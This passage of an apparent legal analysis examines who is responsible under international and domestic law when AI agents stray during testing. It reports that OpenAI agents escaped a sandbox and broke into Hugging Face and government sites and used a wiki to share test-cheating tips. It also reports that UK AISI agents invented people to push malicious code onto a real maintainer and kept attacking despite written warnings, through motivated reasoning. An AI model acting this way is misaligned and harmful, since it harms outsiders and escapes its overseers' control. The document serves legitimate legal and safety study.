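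Other companies have reported similar events. Anthropic revealed that three of its models had broken into three websites during testing, according to eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* Meta has also said that its AI hacked real systems in a test, as Axios reports in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In April, an Anthropic researcher challenged an early version of the company's Mythos model to escape from an isolated system and send a message. The model did so and then built itself a route to the wider internet, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

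### Where the computers, data and users were

OpenAI is in San Francisco and, according to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, Hugging Face is based in New York. Hugging Face's disclosure does not give the location of the affected servers. The only customer data the agents accessed was some search queries (KQ2, 2026). Hugging Face has users worldwide, so some of those queries may have come from abroad. The agents also used accounts on four other services, which OpenAI did not name. Still, the event was mainly a domestic US matter, because one American company's agents entered another's systems, and the rules between states barely address such cases.

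Other OpenAI agents did cross borders. In June, one accessed public and non-public data on the website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, during a health research task, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). Australia's prime minister disclosed this on 24 September (Moon, *OpenAI's agent hacked into an Australian government website*, 2026). Agents also took over a German wiki and used it to share tips on cheating in OpenAI's tests, according to Fortune (2026). *OpenAI agents allegedly scanned a UN data hub over 16,000 times* (Hale, 2026) describes three months of alleged unwanted scanning of a United Nations site.

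The Hugging Face case is much better documented than these, so it is easier to build a hypothetical from it by changing one fact. If the servers had been in France, France would be the territorial state, and the United States would be the acting state only in the weaker sense that a private operator ran the agents from its territory.

### Why OpenAI's conduct is not the United States' conduct

A state is not normally responsible under international law for what private people and companies do. Otherwise, every fraud or burglary an American committed abroad would be a breach by the United States. France cannot rely on the exceptions in the Articles on State Responsibility, because OpenAI is not an organ of the American government and nothing public suggests that officials ordered the test, directed it or controlled the agents. Government contracts with OpenAI would not change this unless an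 agency had commissioned this particular test.

The standard example of a state adopting private conduct afterwards comes from Iran. In 1980 the International Court of Justice held that the students who seized the American embassy in Tehran had not at first acted for Iran, but that their conduct became Iran's own once its leaders approved the occupation and decided to continue it. The US government has not adopted the conduct of OpenAI's agents in this way.

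This also defeats a sovereignty claim, even under France's strict view, because no state penetrated the French systems. France's remaining argument is that the United States should have stopped OpenAI. The Tehran case shows that such a claim can succeed on its own. Even before Iran adopted the students' actions as its own, it was responsible for failing to protect the embassy.

### Due diligence and the *Corfu Channel* case

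The duty France would rely on comes mainly from *Corfu Channel* (1949), in which the court also condemned Britain's minesweeping. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines. The court still held Albania responsible, because a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights.

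The court allowed Britain to prove by inference that Albania knew of the mines, because a state controls the evidence on its own territory. The mines' presence in Albanian waters was not enough on its own to establish knowledge. Albania had watched the channel closely, and lookouts on the coast would have seen anyone laying mines there, so the judges concluded that it must have known. It should then have warned shipping, but it did not try to warn the two destroyers even though it had time.

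The Tallinn experts adapted this duty to cyber operations and attached several conditions:

- The operation must come from the state's territory, or from infrastructure under its control.
- It must be one that would have violated the victim state's rights if the first state had carried it out itself.
- It must have serious adverse consequences.
- The state must know of it. Most of the experts thought it enough that the state should have known.
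- The state must have failed to take measures that were feasible in the circumstances.

A state complies with the duty if it takes reasonable steps, even if they fail. Most of the experts also rejected any general duty to monitor networks or to prevent attacks that are merely possible.

Governments disagree about whether the duty binds them in cyberspace. Those that accept that it does include France, Japan, Denmark, Thailand, Germany, the Netherlands, Estonia and Norway. New Zealand said in 2020 that it was not yet convinced, and Israel has expressed similar doubts.

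The United States has not accepted due diligence as a legal duty either, though it has demanded much the same conduct from others. In July 2021, after criminals in Russia had attacked American companies with ransomware, President Biden said he expected Russia to act against such groups if Russia had enough information, even when the Russian state was not behind them. Biden presented this as an expectation rather than a legal duty, so it is poor evidence that the United States considers itself bound.

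### What the United States would have had to know

If the servers were in France, the dates alone would almost defeat the French claim. The agents attacked from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement by 16 July, but it could not say where the agents came from. OpenAI publicly identified them on 21 July, when the attack was already over and the United States could no longer stop it.

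OpenAI's knowledge does not count as the government's. Axios reports that the company had seen warning signs weeks before the attack, and California makes a similar allegation. If true, this may show that OpenAI was careless, but it does not show that any official knew.

The United States would more clearly have been in breach if someone at OpenAI had told the FBI on Saturday 11 July that its agents were inside servers in France, and the FBI had done nothing until Tuesday. The United States could not then argue that it had no feasible way to act. A state may need months to find hackers who are hiding, but OpenAI could have switched off its own agents, and a phone call might have been enough. France would still have to show serious consequences. Access to internal datasets and a few days of repair work would probably not be serious enough, but a hospital losing access to its records for a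 week would be.

If agents escaped from another test now and entered a French hospital's systems, the United States could not say that it had been unaware of the danger. According to the complaint, OpenAI told California's Attorney General that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Under Article 4 of the Articles on State Responsibility, the officials of a region or federal unit count as organs of the whole state, so the United States would find it hard to claim ignorance of what California's officials know. The federal government also had its own warning, because OpenAI's agents accessed data on American government websites, as CBS News reports in *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data*.

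The law is unsettled on whether knowing of a danger is enough to trigger a state's duty to prevent harm. The Tallinn majority would ask whether the United States knew, or should have known, of the particular operation. In the *Bosnian Genocide* case, the International Court of Justice went further and held that the duty to prevent genocide begins when a state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk. The court was interpreting the Genocide Convention and warned against generalising from its ruling. But environmental law similarly requires a state to act on a known risk of significant harm across its border before the harm begins.

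The broader reading of the duty makes more sense for agents. Under the narrower reading, the duty begins only when officials hear of an attack, so it will rarely have any effect if the attack is over in two or three days. That reading also gives governments a reason not to ask companies about their accidents. The broader duty could require only modest steps, such as making a company show that it has contained its tests before it resumes them. But France would be invoking the broader reading when the United States has not accepted even the narrower one.

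### Why hacking offences fit badly

If no state is responsible, France or Hugging Face could still turn to national law. France could claim jurisdiction over an attack on French servers, but it would have to find a defendant who had the state of mind the offence requires.

Hacking laws generally require intent. The main American statute punishes a person who "intentionally" accesses a computer without authorisation, and the Budapest Convention requires its members to criminalise access "committed intentionally". The law firm HSF Kramer finds the same difficulty with intent in Britain's Computer Misuse Act, whose basic offence requires an intention to secure access and knowledge that the access is unauthorised. A second offence covers recklessness. HSF Kramer reads this as recklessness about the harm from an act the person knowingly took against a computer, although the offence includes "causing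 an act to be done", which might seem to cover an agent's operator. OpenAI's staff did not know that their agents would attack Hugging Face.

OpenAI's staff intended the agents to hack the benchmark's targets, but that is not an intention to enter Hugging Face. The transcripts are closer to evidence of a guilty mind, since some agents recorded that the attack was outside their task. But no court treats an AI agent as a person who can commit a crime, or treats its reasoning as its operator's. The law professor Gabriel Weil, whom eNCA quotes, points out that OpenAI would be liable if an employee had broken into Hugging Face, but that the law treats an agent's break-in very differently.

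Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, also doubts that a prosecution would succeed. He thinks the company would have to be at least reckless, which he describes as being "substantially certain" that the crime would occur and going ahead anyway. That standard seems too demanding, because American criminal law usually defines recklessness as consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A company that had seen many escapes and changed nothing might meet the usual definition. Prosecutors would still need an offence for which recklessness is enough, and simple unauthorised access is not one.

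### The negligence route

A civil claim for negligence does not require proof of intent. Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused damage for which the law allows compensation. HSF Kramer thinks courts can apply these familiar principles to an agent, though this has not been tested.

The evidence on whether OpenAI took enough care is mixed. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, told Scientific American that the test was "totally normal" and that people had run similar ones for years. In the same article, Stephen Casper of Harvard said he was surprised that OpenAI did not already monitor an agent's whole course of action, rather than single steps, and that such monitoring should be standard. Evidence that others tested in the same way would help OpenAI but would not prove that it took enough care. In 1932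 an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for going to sea without working radios, even though most of the industry did the same, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

OpenAI's best defence is probably that the agents escaped through a flaw nobody knew about. But the company had removed the models' usual restrictions and was testing their ability to break into software, so it should have expected them to find flaws in their own enclosure. As Calo also argues, after the disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, the next company will find it even harder to argue that it could not have foreseen an escape.

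Proving the right kind of damage may be harder than proving fault. American courts are reluctant to award compensation in negligence for purely financial loss. In 2019 California's Supreme Court refused it to businesses that lost trade because of a huge gas leak nearby. Hugging Face's losses were mainly the costs of hiring investigators and rebuilding systems, though it could argue that the agents had damaged its property. A hospital whose patients suffered physical harm would have a much simpler claim.

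If the servers were in France, the civil claim would be considerably different, because a French court would normally apply the law of the country where the damage occurred. Article 1242 of the French Civil Code makes people liable for harm caused by things in their custody, without proof of fault. Courts developed this rule for physical objects such as machines, and it is doubtful whether it covers software. If it does, Hugging Face would not need to prove carelessness, but OpenAI could reply that it no longer had custody of agents that had escaped. To collect any damages, Hugging Face would probably need an American court to enforce the judgment.

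Hugging Face will not test any of this in court soon. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the company would not take legal action "at this time" and asked lawmakers to adapt the law instead. Hugging Face and OpenAI had been working together on the investigation, and OpenAI had given Hugging Face access to its models for defensive work, so a lawsuit would have had drawbacks for Hugging Face beyond the legal fees.

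### California's lawsuit

American state governments have been less forgiving. Fifteen states jointly demanded an explanation from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Alabama issued a subpoena in August (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026), and California went to court on 16 November.

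California is suing the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in the Superior Court in San Francisco, according to Barmann's *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight of AI* (2026). The state claims that the testing is a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as clean air or a usable road. It also claims that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public by giving assurances that it tested dangerous models under strict control.

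Neither claim requires proof that anyone at OpenAI meant to enter Hugging Face's systems. California argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The nuisance claim has some precedent in a 2017 case, in which a California appeals court upheld a nuisance ruling against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing the danger. A test meant to stay inside a company's own network is rather different from an advertised product, so California's evidence about earlier escapes may be decisive.

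California wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the risky activity and pay civil penalties. Barmann reports that it also wants damages. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has ruled on the allegations, which Attorney General Rob Bonta was still presenting to the public a week after filing the suit (The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026).

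The complaint mentions foreign government databases with sensitive health information among the agents' targets. But California is suing on behalf of its own people, and penalties would not compensate Australia. A court order requiring better containment could help foreign governments more, since it would protect computers wherever they are. Those governments would have no say in its terms, however, and California could settle without consulting them.

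### Whether anyone had to tell a foreign government

With the servers in France, Hugging Face might have had to report the intrusion to French authorities. EU data protection law requires a company to notify the regulator of a personal data breach, where feasible within 72 hours of learning of it. This includes accidental breaches, so the duty applies even if the intruder was an AI agent. Companies covered by the EU's NIS2 directive on network security must also submit an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. These duties fall on the victim, and Hugging Face did not know whose agents were responsible until OpenAI came forward.

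The developer's duties are weaker. Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, companies with the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Act's definition includes death, serious harm to property, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. HSF Kramer leaves open whether the Hugging Face intrusion qualifies, but judging by the known damage, it probably doesn't. The Act also largely excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI never intended to release the prototype that, according to Axios, did most of the hacking.

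California's AI law did not require OpenAI to report the intrusion either. According to KQED, developers must notify the state of a critical safety incident within 15 days, but only if it kills or injures someone or causes catastrophic harm. The law also excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running. California says its subpoenas produced only some public information and a few dozen redacted messages that described selected incidents in general terms. A foreign government, which has no subpoena power in San Francisco, would probably get less.

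No general rule obliges a company to tell a foreign government that its agents have entered that country's computers. Australia learned of the Medicare incident from an OpenAI email, which TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government* describes as oddly cheerful. OpenAI handled the Hugging Face intrusion as a security incident but the similar takeover of the German wiki as "misalignment", meaning unwanted behaviour by a model, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*. The company says that no clear industry standard exists for reporting such behaviour and that its own practices need to expand. Until they do, whether a foreign government hears of an intrusion may depend on how the company classifies it.

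States may themselves have a duty to warn. In *Corfu Channel*, Albania was held responsible largely because it failed to warn of a danger it knew about. If American officials learned from OpenAI that its agents were still inside a French network, the same reasoning would require them to tell France. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, states agreed to notify one another of nuclear accidents that could cause significant radiological harm across borders. A similar treaty for AI agents would make the duty to warn clearer, but none exists.

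### If the model had been Chinese

Bruce Schneier, an American security expert, asked how governments would have reacted if the model had been Chinese. KQED similarly asked Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, to imagine that a foreign state had carried out the same intrusion on purpose. Chaudhry said "we would likely call this a dangerous act of cyber-espionage" and that he would expect an indictment or sanctions to follow.

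That is a harsher scenario than Schneier's, because a deliberate intrusion by a state is the state's own act. An accident at a Chinese company would be no more China's act than OpenAI's was America's. But governments might not have believed it was an accident. Before OpenAI came forward, many experts assumed that a foreign government was probing Hugging Face's defences, according to AEI, an American think tank. If the intrusion had been traced to a company in Beijing, its claim that a test had gone wrong would have sounded like a cover story. In the Claude campaign, a member of Congress blamed China's government on much weaker public evidence.

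Some of this suspicion would be reasonable. OpenAI admitted what had happened and let outsiders read its agents' transcripts, and a Chinese company that refused to do so would deserve less trust. But if Washington would have expected Beijing to restrain the company after the first escape, as it expected Moscow to restrain ransomware gangs, it can hardly object when France or Australia expects the same of Washington. The United States and China trust each other too little for either to give the other the benefit of the doubt. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, who worked on cyber talks between the two countries for more than a decade, says in Hendrix's *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance* (2026) that trust was low from the beginning.

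A Chinese model also doesn't necessarily have a Chinese operator. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, to analyse the attack after American hosted models refused to do so. If investigators had found that the intruder was also running GLM-5.2, they could have inferred who trained the model, but not who ran the agents or from which country.

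## The UK AI Security Institute incident: responsibility for a government's agents

About two weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, agents run by the British government began targeting strangers on the internet. The AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government, had given them a hacking exercise. The targets were not critical infrastructure, and AISI found no resulting harm. But a state body ran these agents, whereas a claim over the Hugging Face intrusion would fail mainly because no state carried it out.

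### What the agents did

AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to complete a task such as finding a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it made 122 runs with seven models. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents in ten of those runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

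One Mythos 5 agent carried out most of the actions in a single long effort. It found an open-source project on the code-sharing platform GitHub and apparently mistook it for part of the exercise. It tried to insert malicious code into the project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept the change, but the maintainer refused. The agent also sent messages meant to persuade real people, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. One agent posted public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

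AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so none of them had escaped. The access was partly for downloading tools and partly to match the conditions a human attacker would have. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking and had not told the agents to avoid outsiders. In some runs a faulty prompt made the exercise appear unsolvable within the agent's scope, but agents in other runs misbehaved even though they had what they needed. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet and the missing filters.

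AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, the fourth day, and AISI stopped every run within an hour. It told GitHub before publishing its account on 4 August, and GitHub confirmed that the agents had broken its terms of service. AISI and GitHub removed what the agents had left behind and notified the users the agents had dealt with. AISI acknowledged that in several cases only people's vigilance had stopped the agents.

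AISI also paused its riskiest cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, which AISI published on 1 October 2026, reported that the institute had tightened control of internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, and could resume most of the paused tests. The National Cyber Security Centre, another government body, helped AISI.

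Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) describe AISI's own inquiry in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and say that AISI is sharing the transcripts with METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face intrusion, for an independent review. Anthropic has also published an analysis. METR's view should carry more weight than either, since AISI ran the agents and Anthropic built the model responsible for most of the trouble.

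### Why a government's accident is different

Article 4 of the Articles on State Responsibility covers every state organ, whatever its function or rank, and AISI is clearly one. In a post by AISI (2024), its chair recalled joining the UK government to lead the team that AISI grew out of. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, who also advises the Prime Minister on AI, calls it a government body in the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. It makes no difference that AISI does research rather than policing or espionage, since the International Law Commission's commentary treats even a ministry's commercial dealings as conduct of the state.

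Foreign governments therefore have a possible claim against the United Kingdom that they would not have against the United States over OpenAI. But the people targeted may be worse off. Hugging Face could sue OpenAI in an American court, but an American programmer who sued the British government there would face state immunity, the rule that one state's courts generally do not try another state. In 2017 a federal appeals court in Washington dismissed a claim against Ethiopia by an American who said its government had put spyware on his computer in Maryland. The court held that the exception for wrongs committed in the United States did not apply because part of the alleged wrong had happened abroad. The programmer could sue in England, but would have to show a loss that English law compensates.

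### Whether Article 7 covers an agent

Under Article 7, a government is responsible for people acting in an official capacity even when they exceed or ignore their orders, so it cannot escape responsibility by showing that it ordered something else. In the *Youmans* case of 1926, a claims commission held Mexico responsible for soldiers who were sent to protect three Americans from a mob but fired on the Americans instead.

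An AI agent looks rather like one of those soldiers, since the state gives it a task and the means to carry it out, and it then does something nobody ordered. The rule's purpose also seems to apply to agents, because if a government could avoid responsibility by adding "do not attack outsiders" to a prompt, every government would do so.

The wording of Article 7 fits less well, because it is written for someone who holds an official position, and no law makes Mythos 5 a British official. It is also unclear which instruction AISI's agents disobeyed, because AISI had not told them to leave outsiders alone.

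Bérénice Boutin, an international lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, offers a way round this in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*. She argues that attribution always depends on human conduct, but not necessarily the conduct of the person operating the system. Her example is an air-defence system that fires automatically once someone has activated it. The operator may be able to abort an attack but has very little time or information for doing so. The conduct that matters is therefore the decision to deploy the system and set its limits. The article is about military AI, but she considers many of its arguments relevant to other uses of AI by states.

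On this approach, AISI's conduct consists of its officials' decisions to run the agents with open internet access and without the usual filters or anyone watching live. Article 4 is enough to make those decisions acts of the United Kingdom. Article 7 would matter if a researcher had connected an agent to the internet against AISI's rules, but nothing in AISI's account suggests that this happened.

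Boutin considers treating the AI itself as the state's agent, but only for future systems so independent that their link to any human decision is too weak. The state might then be responsible under Article 8 because the system acts on the state's instructions, and Article 7 would cover cases where the system exceeds them. She sees a serious drawback, since this would imply that software can be an agent in its own right and would support giving it legal personality.

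The two routes lead to the same result for AISI, but they could lead to different results in other cases. Boutin requires a causal link between the human decision and the breach, so a government could argue that its agent's actions were too remote from anything its officials decided. It could not make this argument if the agent counted as an organ, or under Schmitt's simpler view that it is enough for the state's own unit to have launched the operation.

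Boutin's route is still the better one, provided courts do not excuse officials merely because of the instructions they gave. Järviniemi and colleagues' experiments show how little an instruction may achieve. They took the agent's summary of its work from just before it submitted the malicious code, and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then let Mythos 5 continue in a simulation with no internet connection. Even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in all 25 trials. When they asked the model directly, it mostly answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope.

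They then added a section telling the model not to attack, and it still attacked in three of 25 trials. They put the section in the summary, and it might have had more effect in the original task. But if the failure rate is anywhere near 12 per cent, the main safeguard is limiting the agent's access, which officials control. If an official connects such a model to the internet with only a written warning to restrain it, that decision is the most important one, and its link to any resulting intrusion is not remote.

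### Whether the United Kingdom broke a rule

Attribution is only half the test, and the other half is much harder to satisfy. AISI did not say in its *Incident Report* where the targeted people live. If they all live in Britain, there is no dispute between states. Suppose instead that the maintainer lives in France and the other people the agent approached live in Germany.

A state's sovereignty covers the computers on its territory, whoever owns them, so it does not help Britain that its targets were private. Private ownership matters mainly to the Tallinn Manual's second ground, interference with a government function, and maintaining a hobby project is plainly not a government function.

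The failure of the attempts helps Britain more. Criminal law punishes attempts, but international law has no general rule against them, and a state that prepares a breach has usually not yet committed one. In 1997 the International Court of Justice held that Czechoslovakia breached a treaty with Hungary when it diverted the Danube, but not when it built the dam to do so. By the same reasoning, offering malicious code to a French programmer who turns it down is not yet an intrusion into a French computer.

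One attempt got slightly further when a suspicious member of the public ran the malicious code in a sandbox, an isolated environment for examining such programs. According to AISI's technical report, which Willison quotes, the agent "briefly had access to their sandbox". If that sandbox was in France, the French test of unauthorised penetration by a state may well be met. Running suspicious code to examine it is hardly an invitation to its sender, though Britain could reply that the person chose to run it. The agents' other conduct is harder to fit under the French test. They opened GitHub accounts under false names, which breaks the site's rules but is not obviously a penetration. France also objects to any effects that a state produces on its territory by digital means, and on that wording even the deceptive messages might count.

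Under the threshold view, which Germany and the Netherlands hold, there was almost certainly no breach. No equipment broke, no service stopped, and cleanup meant deleting accounts and code. The result could have been different if the maintainer had accepted the change and the code had spread to the project's users. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) reports that in one of Anthropic's own test incidents, a Claude model published a malicious software package and 15 machines installed it.

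Britain denies that sovereignty is a separate rule of international law. On that view, it breached nothing, because the agents coerced no government. That view would not bind a court, which would decide for itself what customary law requires. On the same view, if a Chinese or Russian government laboratory ran the same test and its agents targeted British programmers, Britain could complain of bad behaviour but not of an unlawful act.

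A voluntary standard fits the incident better than any binding rule. Under the UN cyber norms, states should take reasonable steps to protect the integrity of the software supply chain and to prevent the use of harmful hidden functions. An AI agent run by the British government tried to put such a function into a public project. AISI did not intend this, but it left the agents unwatched for days, which falls short of reasonable steps.

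### Whose mistake it was

If a court did find a breach, Britain might plead an honest and reasonable mistake, although the law of sovereignty may not allow that excuse. Mythos 5 repeatedly described the maintainer as a simulated character. Järviniemi and colleagues tested its reasons and found many invalid. For example, it took the maintainer's use of AI coding tools as a sign that the maintainer was an AI planted by the exercise's designers, although many human programmers use such tools. The invalid reasons all supported the conclusion that let the agent continue. The investigators call this motivated reasoning. They suspect that training rewarded it, but they had no access to the training and treat this as a hypothesis.

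The British officials held no false belief about the maintainer, because they did not know the agent had found one. They did mistakenly think that the agents would stay within the exercise, but it is doubtful whether that was reasonable. On 21 July, four days before the unsanctioned actions began, OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and AISI reported in a post that it had found cheating in all its cyber evaluations. AISI says that it had accepted the risk of internet access for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

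Britain would therefore have a fairly weak defence under the foreseeability standard discussed in connection with NotPetya. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of its runs, OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra did so in 32 per cent, and two models never did. The rates in real tests may differ, because Astra usually said that the results it was seeing were fabricated, and some of the better-behaved models often suspected that their conduct was being tested. But the next government to do this would have a weaker defence than Britain, because any government laboratory can now read that such attempts are common and occur with models from more than one company.

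### What other states' silence means

Neither AISI's accounts nor Axios' coverage mentions a protest by another government. Some may have complained privately.

Governments' silence is weak evidence that the conduct was lawful. As with Retadup, silence counts only if governments were in a position to react, and some may not know they have anything to protest about. AISI notified GitHub, its users and other affected parties, but did not say publicly which countries they were in. A protest would also have achieved little, since AISI had already stopped the tests, admitted what it had done and changed its methods. Under the Articles on State Responsibility, a state that commits a wrong must stop and, where circumstances require, give assurances that it will not happen again. AISI had in effect done both, though it gave its assurances to the public and not to any injured state.

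Self-interest may also matter, because governments that run similar tests have a reason not to establish that a state breaches international law when its agent strays. AISI belongs to an international network of government testing bodies and has agreements with its counterparts in several countries.

No government has lost the right to complain later. A state can lose a claim by acquiescing in its lapse, but a few months of silence is far too short for that. In 1992 the International Court of Justice allowed Nauru to proceed with a claim against Australia over phosphate mining that it had filed 21 years after independence. Nauru had raised the matter in the meantime, so a government that wants to preserve its claim would do well to send at least a short note. The silence suggests that governments do not consider a failed and promptly disclosed intrusion worth a dispute, which is roughly what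 one would expect if most of them apply a threshold in practice.

### The ownership principle

Ciaran Martin, who used to run the National Cyber Security Centre, proposes in *Control. Ownership. Perspective* a simple starting point for deciding responsibility, which is that for every AI agent "someone owns it and is responsible for it". He calls this the Watling Principle after Jack Watling, a military analyst at the Royal United Services Institute. In Watling's example, a commander who bombs a building full of civilians, believing them to be enemy fighters, is responsible for the deaths, and would be equally responsible if the commander had sent in a swarm of robots instead.

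Martin finds the same principle in how Western governments blamed North Korea for the unintended damage of WannaCry and Russia for that of NotPetya, though the blame was more political than legal. He holds AISI responsible for the 2026 incident, rather than Anthropic or OpenAI, because AISI ran the operation. The AI Incident Database, a public register, likewise lists the two companies as developers and AISI as the deployer.

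This is the right result, but "owner" is misleading. Anthropic owns Mythos 5 in the ordinary sense, and AISI had permission to use it. Martin evidently means the operator, who sets the agent's task and gives it access. A government operator also cannot pass the responsibility on to its supplier. Boutin argues that a state acquiring military AI must test it and press the supplier for information, and that wilful blindness is no excuse. AISI exists to do that kind of testing, so it would be perverse for the law to discourage it. Holding the tester responsible need not discourage testing, since the obvious response is to test behind a better barrier.

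The principle is most useful when the parties are in different countries. If a British government body tested an American company's model on servers rented in Ireland and the agent disabled a clinic's network in France, France could hold Britain responsible, because Article 4 applies wherever an organ acts. Ireland, where the agent's traffic came from, would be responsible only for failing to act once it knew, and only if it accepts a duty to do so. The same is true of the United States. The developer's nationality does not matter. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model. If agents running on Kimi K3 had strayed into French networks during that work, France would have had no reason to accuse China, but it might have had a claim against Britain, the United States or both, depending on which of them ran the agents.

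If the British tester is a private company, no state is directly responsible, and the ownership principle becomes a rule for courts to apply. It gives the clinic an obvious defendant, which helps when the evidence is spread over three countries. But it should not be the only rule, because the developer trained the model, agreed to remove its filters, and alone knows how the training might have produced the behaviour. EU product-liability rules due to apply to products marketed after 9 December 2026 cover software and do not require an injured person to prove carelessness, though a model supplied only for testing may fall outside them. The cloud host usually doesn't know what its customer's agent is doing, but it can disconnect the machine in minutes, so it seems fair to hold it responsible if it ignores a warning.

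Lemieux and Abouzeid, two researchers at Georgetown University, divide the work of prevention among developers, testing partners, operators and platforms, and treat legal liability as a separate question. This is useful because several parties may each be able to prevent an accident, but a victim needs to know whom to sue. If everyone shares liability from the start, a victim such as a clinic may wait years while three companies blame one another.

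Even if "owner" means operator, the operator's role may be split. Anthropic disclosed four incidents during exercises that an outside partner had built. Its models were told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. OpenAI had a similar incident with its testing partner Irregular. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes a source who blamed such cases on the companies' failure to agree fully on procedures and safeguards. When one company sets the task and another controls the network, both are partly operators. They should be required to agree in advance on who can stop the agent, and both should be held responsible towards outsiders if they have not.

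The other complication is that one agent can use another. AISI's agent tried to get strangers' AI coding tools to run malicious code. If a German programmer's assistant had obeyed and harmed the programmer's employer, AISI should be responsible, because its agent gave the instruction. Read literally, Martin's principle would wrongly hold the programmer responsible, as the assistant's owner. A programmer who had let the assistant run anything it found online might still have to bear some of the loss.

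## Japan's law on disabling foreign servers: necessity and countermeasures

Japan now has a law that allows its police and armed forces to break into foreign computers deliberately, whereas Britain's agents attacked strangers by accident. Parliament passed it in May 2025, and the powers to enter and disable attackers' servers took effect on 1 October 2026. The law gives these powers to people, not AI agents, but it is still a useful test for agents because it requires a government to say in advance when it may enter a foreign computer without consent.

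### Who may act and who must approve

The National Cybersecurity Office's *サイバー対処能力強化法及び同整備法について* (2025), a set of Japanese government slides, describes the powers, which belong mainly to police officers designated by the head of the National Police Agency. Before acting, an officer must find traffic or programs used, or suspected of being used, in a cyberattack, and conclude that serious harm to life, body or property is likely without urgent action. The officer may then order the server's administrator to deal with the problem, or may deal with it remotely.

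In a remote operation, officers log in to the server, for example through a security weakness, and look for the attack program. They then stop or delete it, or change the settings to lock the attackers out. If the attackers hijacked the server, the police can often get in the same way, unless the attackers have since closed that opening.

The prime minister may order the Self-Defense Forces, Japan's military, to work jointly with the police if three conditions are met. The attack must be highly organised, come from abroad and target important computers, such as those of the government or of designated infrastructure operators (257 as of July 2025). The military's special skills or information must be indispensable, and the commission that oversees the police must agree. The forces may also protect their own computers and those of American forces in Japan.

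An independent five-member commission must approve each measure beforehand. The prime minister appoints its members with parliament's consent. If there is no time for prior approval, the police or the military must notify the commission promptly afterwards, and it may issue recommendations.

When the server is abroad, or the officers have no good reason to think it is in Japan, only National Police Agency officers may act for the police. They must first consult the Foreign Minister, who checks that international law permits the measure. The slides mention an exception for urgent cases to the commission's approval, but none to this consultation. Under the National Security Council's December 2025 guideline, *アクセス・無害化措置の運用に関する指針*, the council of senior ministers also considers a response policy before any measure on a foreign server. Such a policy would typically cover a whole campaign of repeated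 attacks by one group using the same methods. The guideline also refers to the officers' duty to notify the server's administrator.

The government's powers to collect communications data, a large part of the law, do not take effect until 23 November 2027, according to Recorded Future's *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026). With the commission's approval, the government will then be able to collect internet traffic without users' consent if at least one end is abroad, including traffic that merely passes through Japan. Software must extract technical data, such as internet addresses and commands, and delete the rest. Most traffic across the Pacific passes through Japan, so this could reveal a great deal about attackers' networks. The police are already allowed to disable foreign servers, but they do not yet have this data, which may become their best means of finding those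 servers.

### GMO's request and the thousand servers

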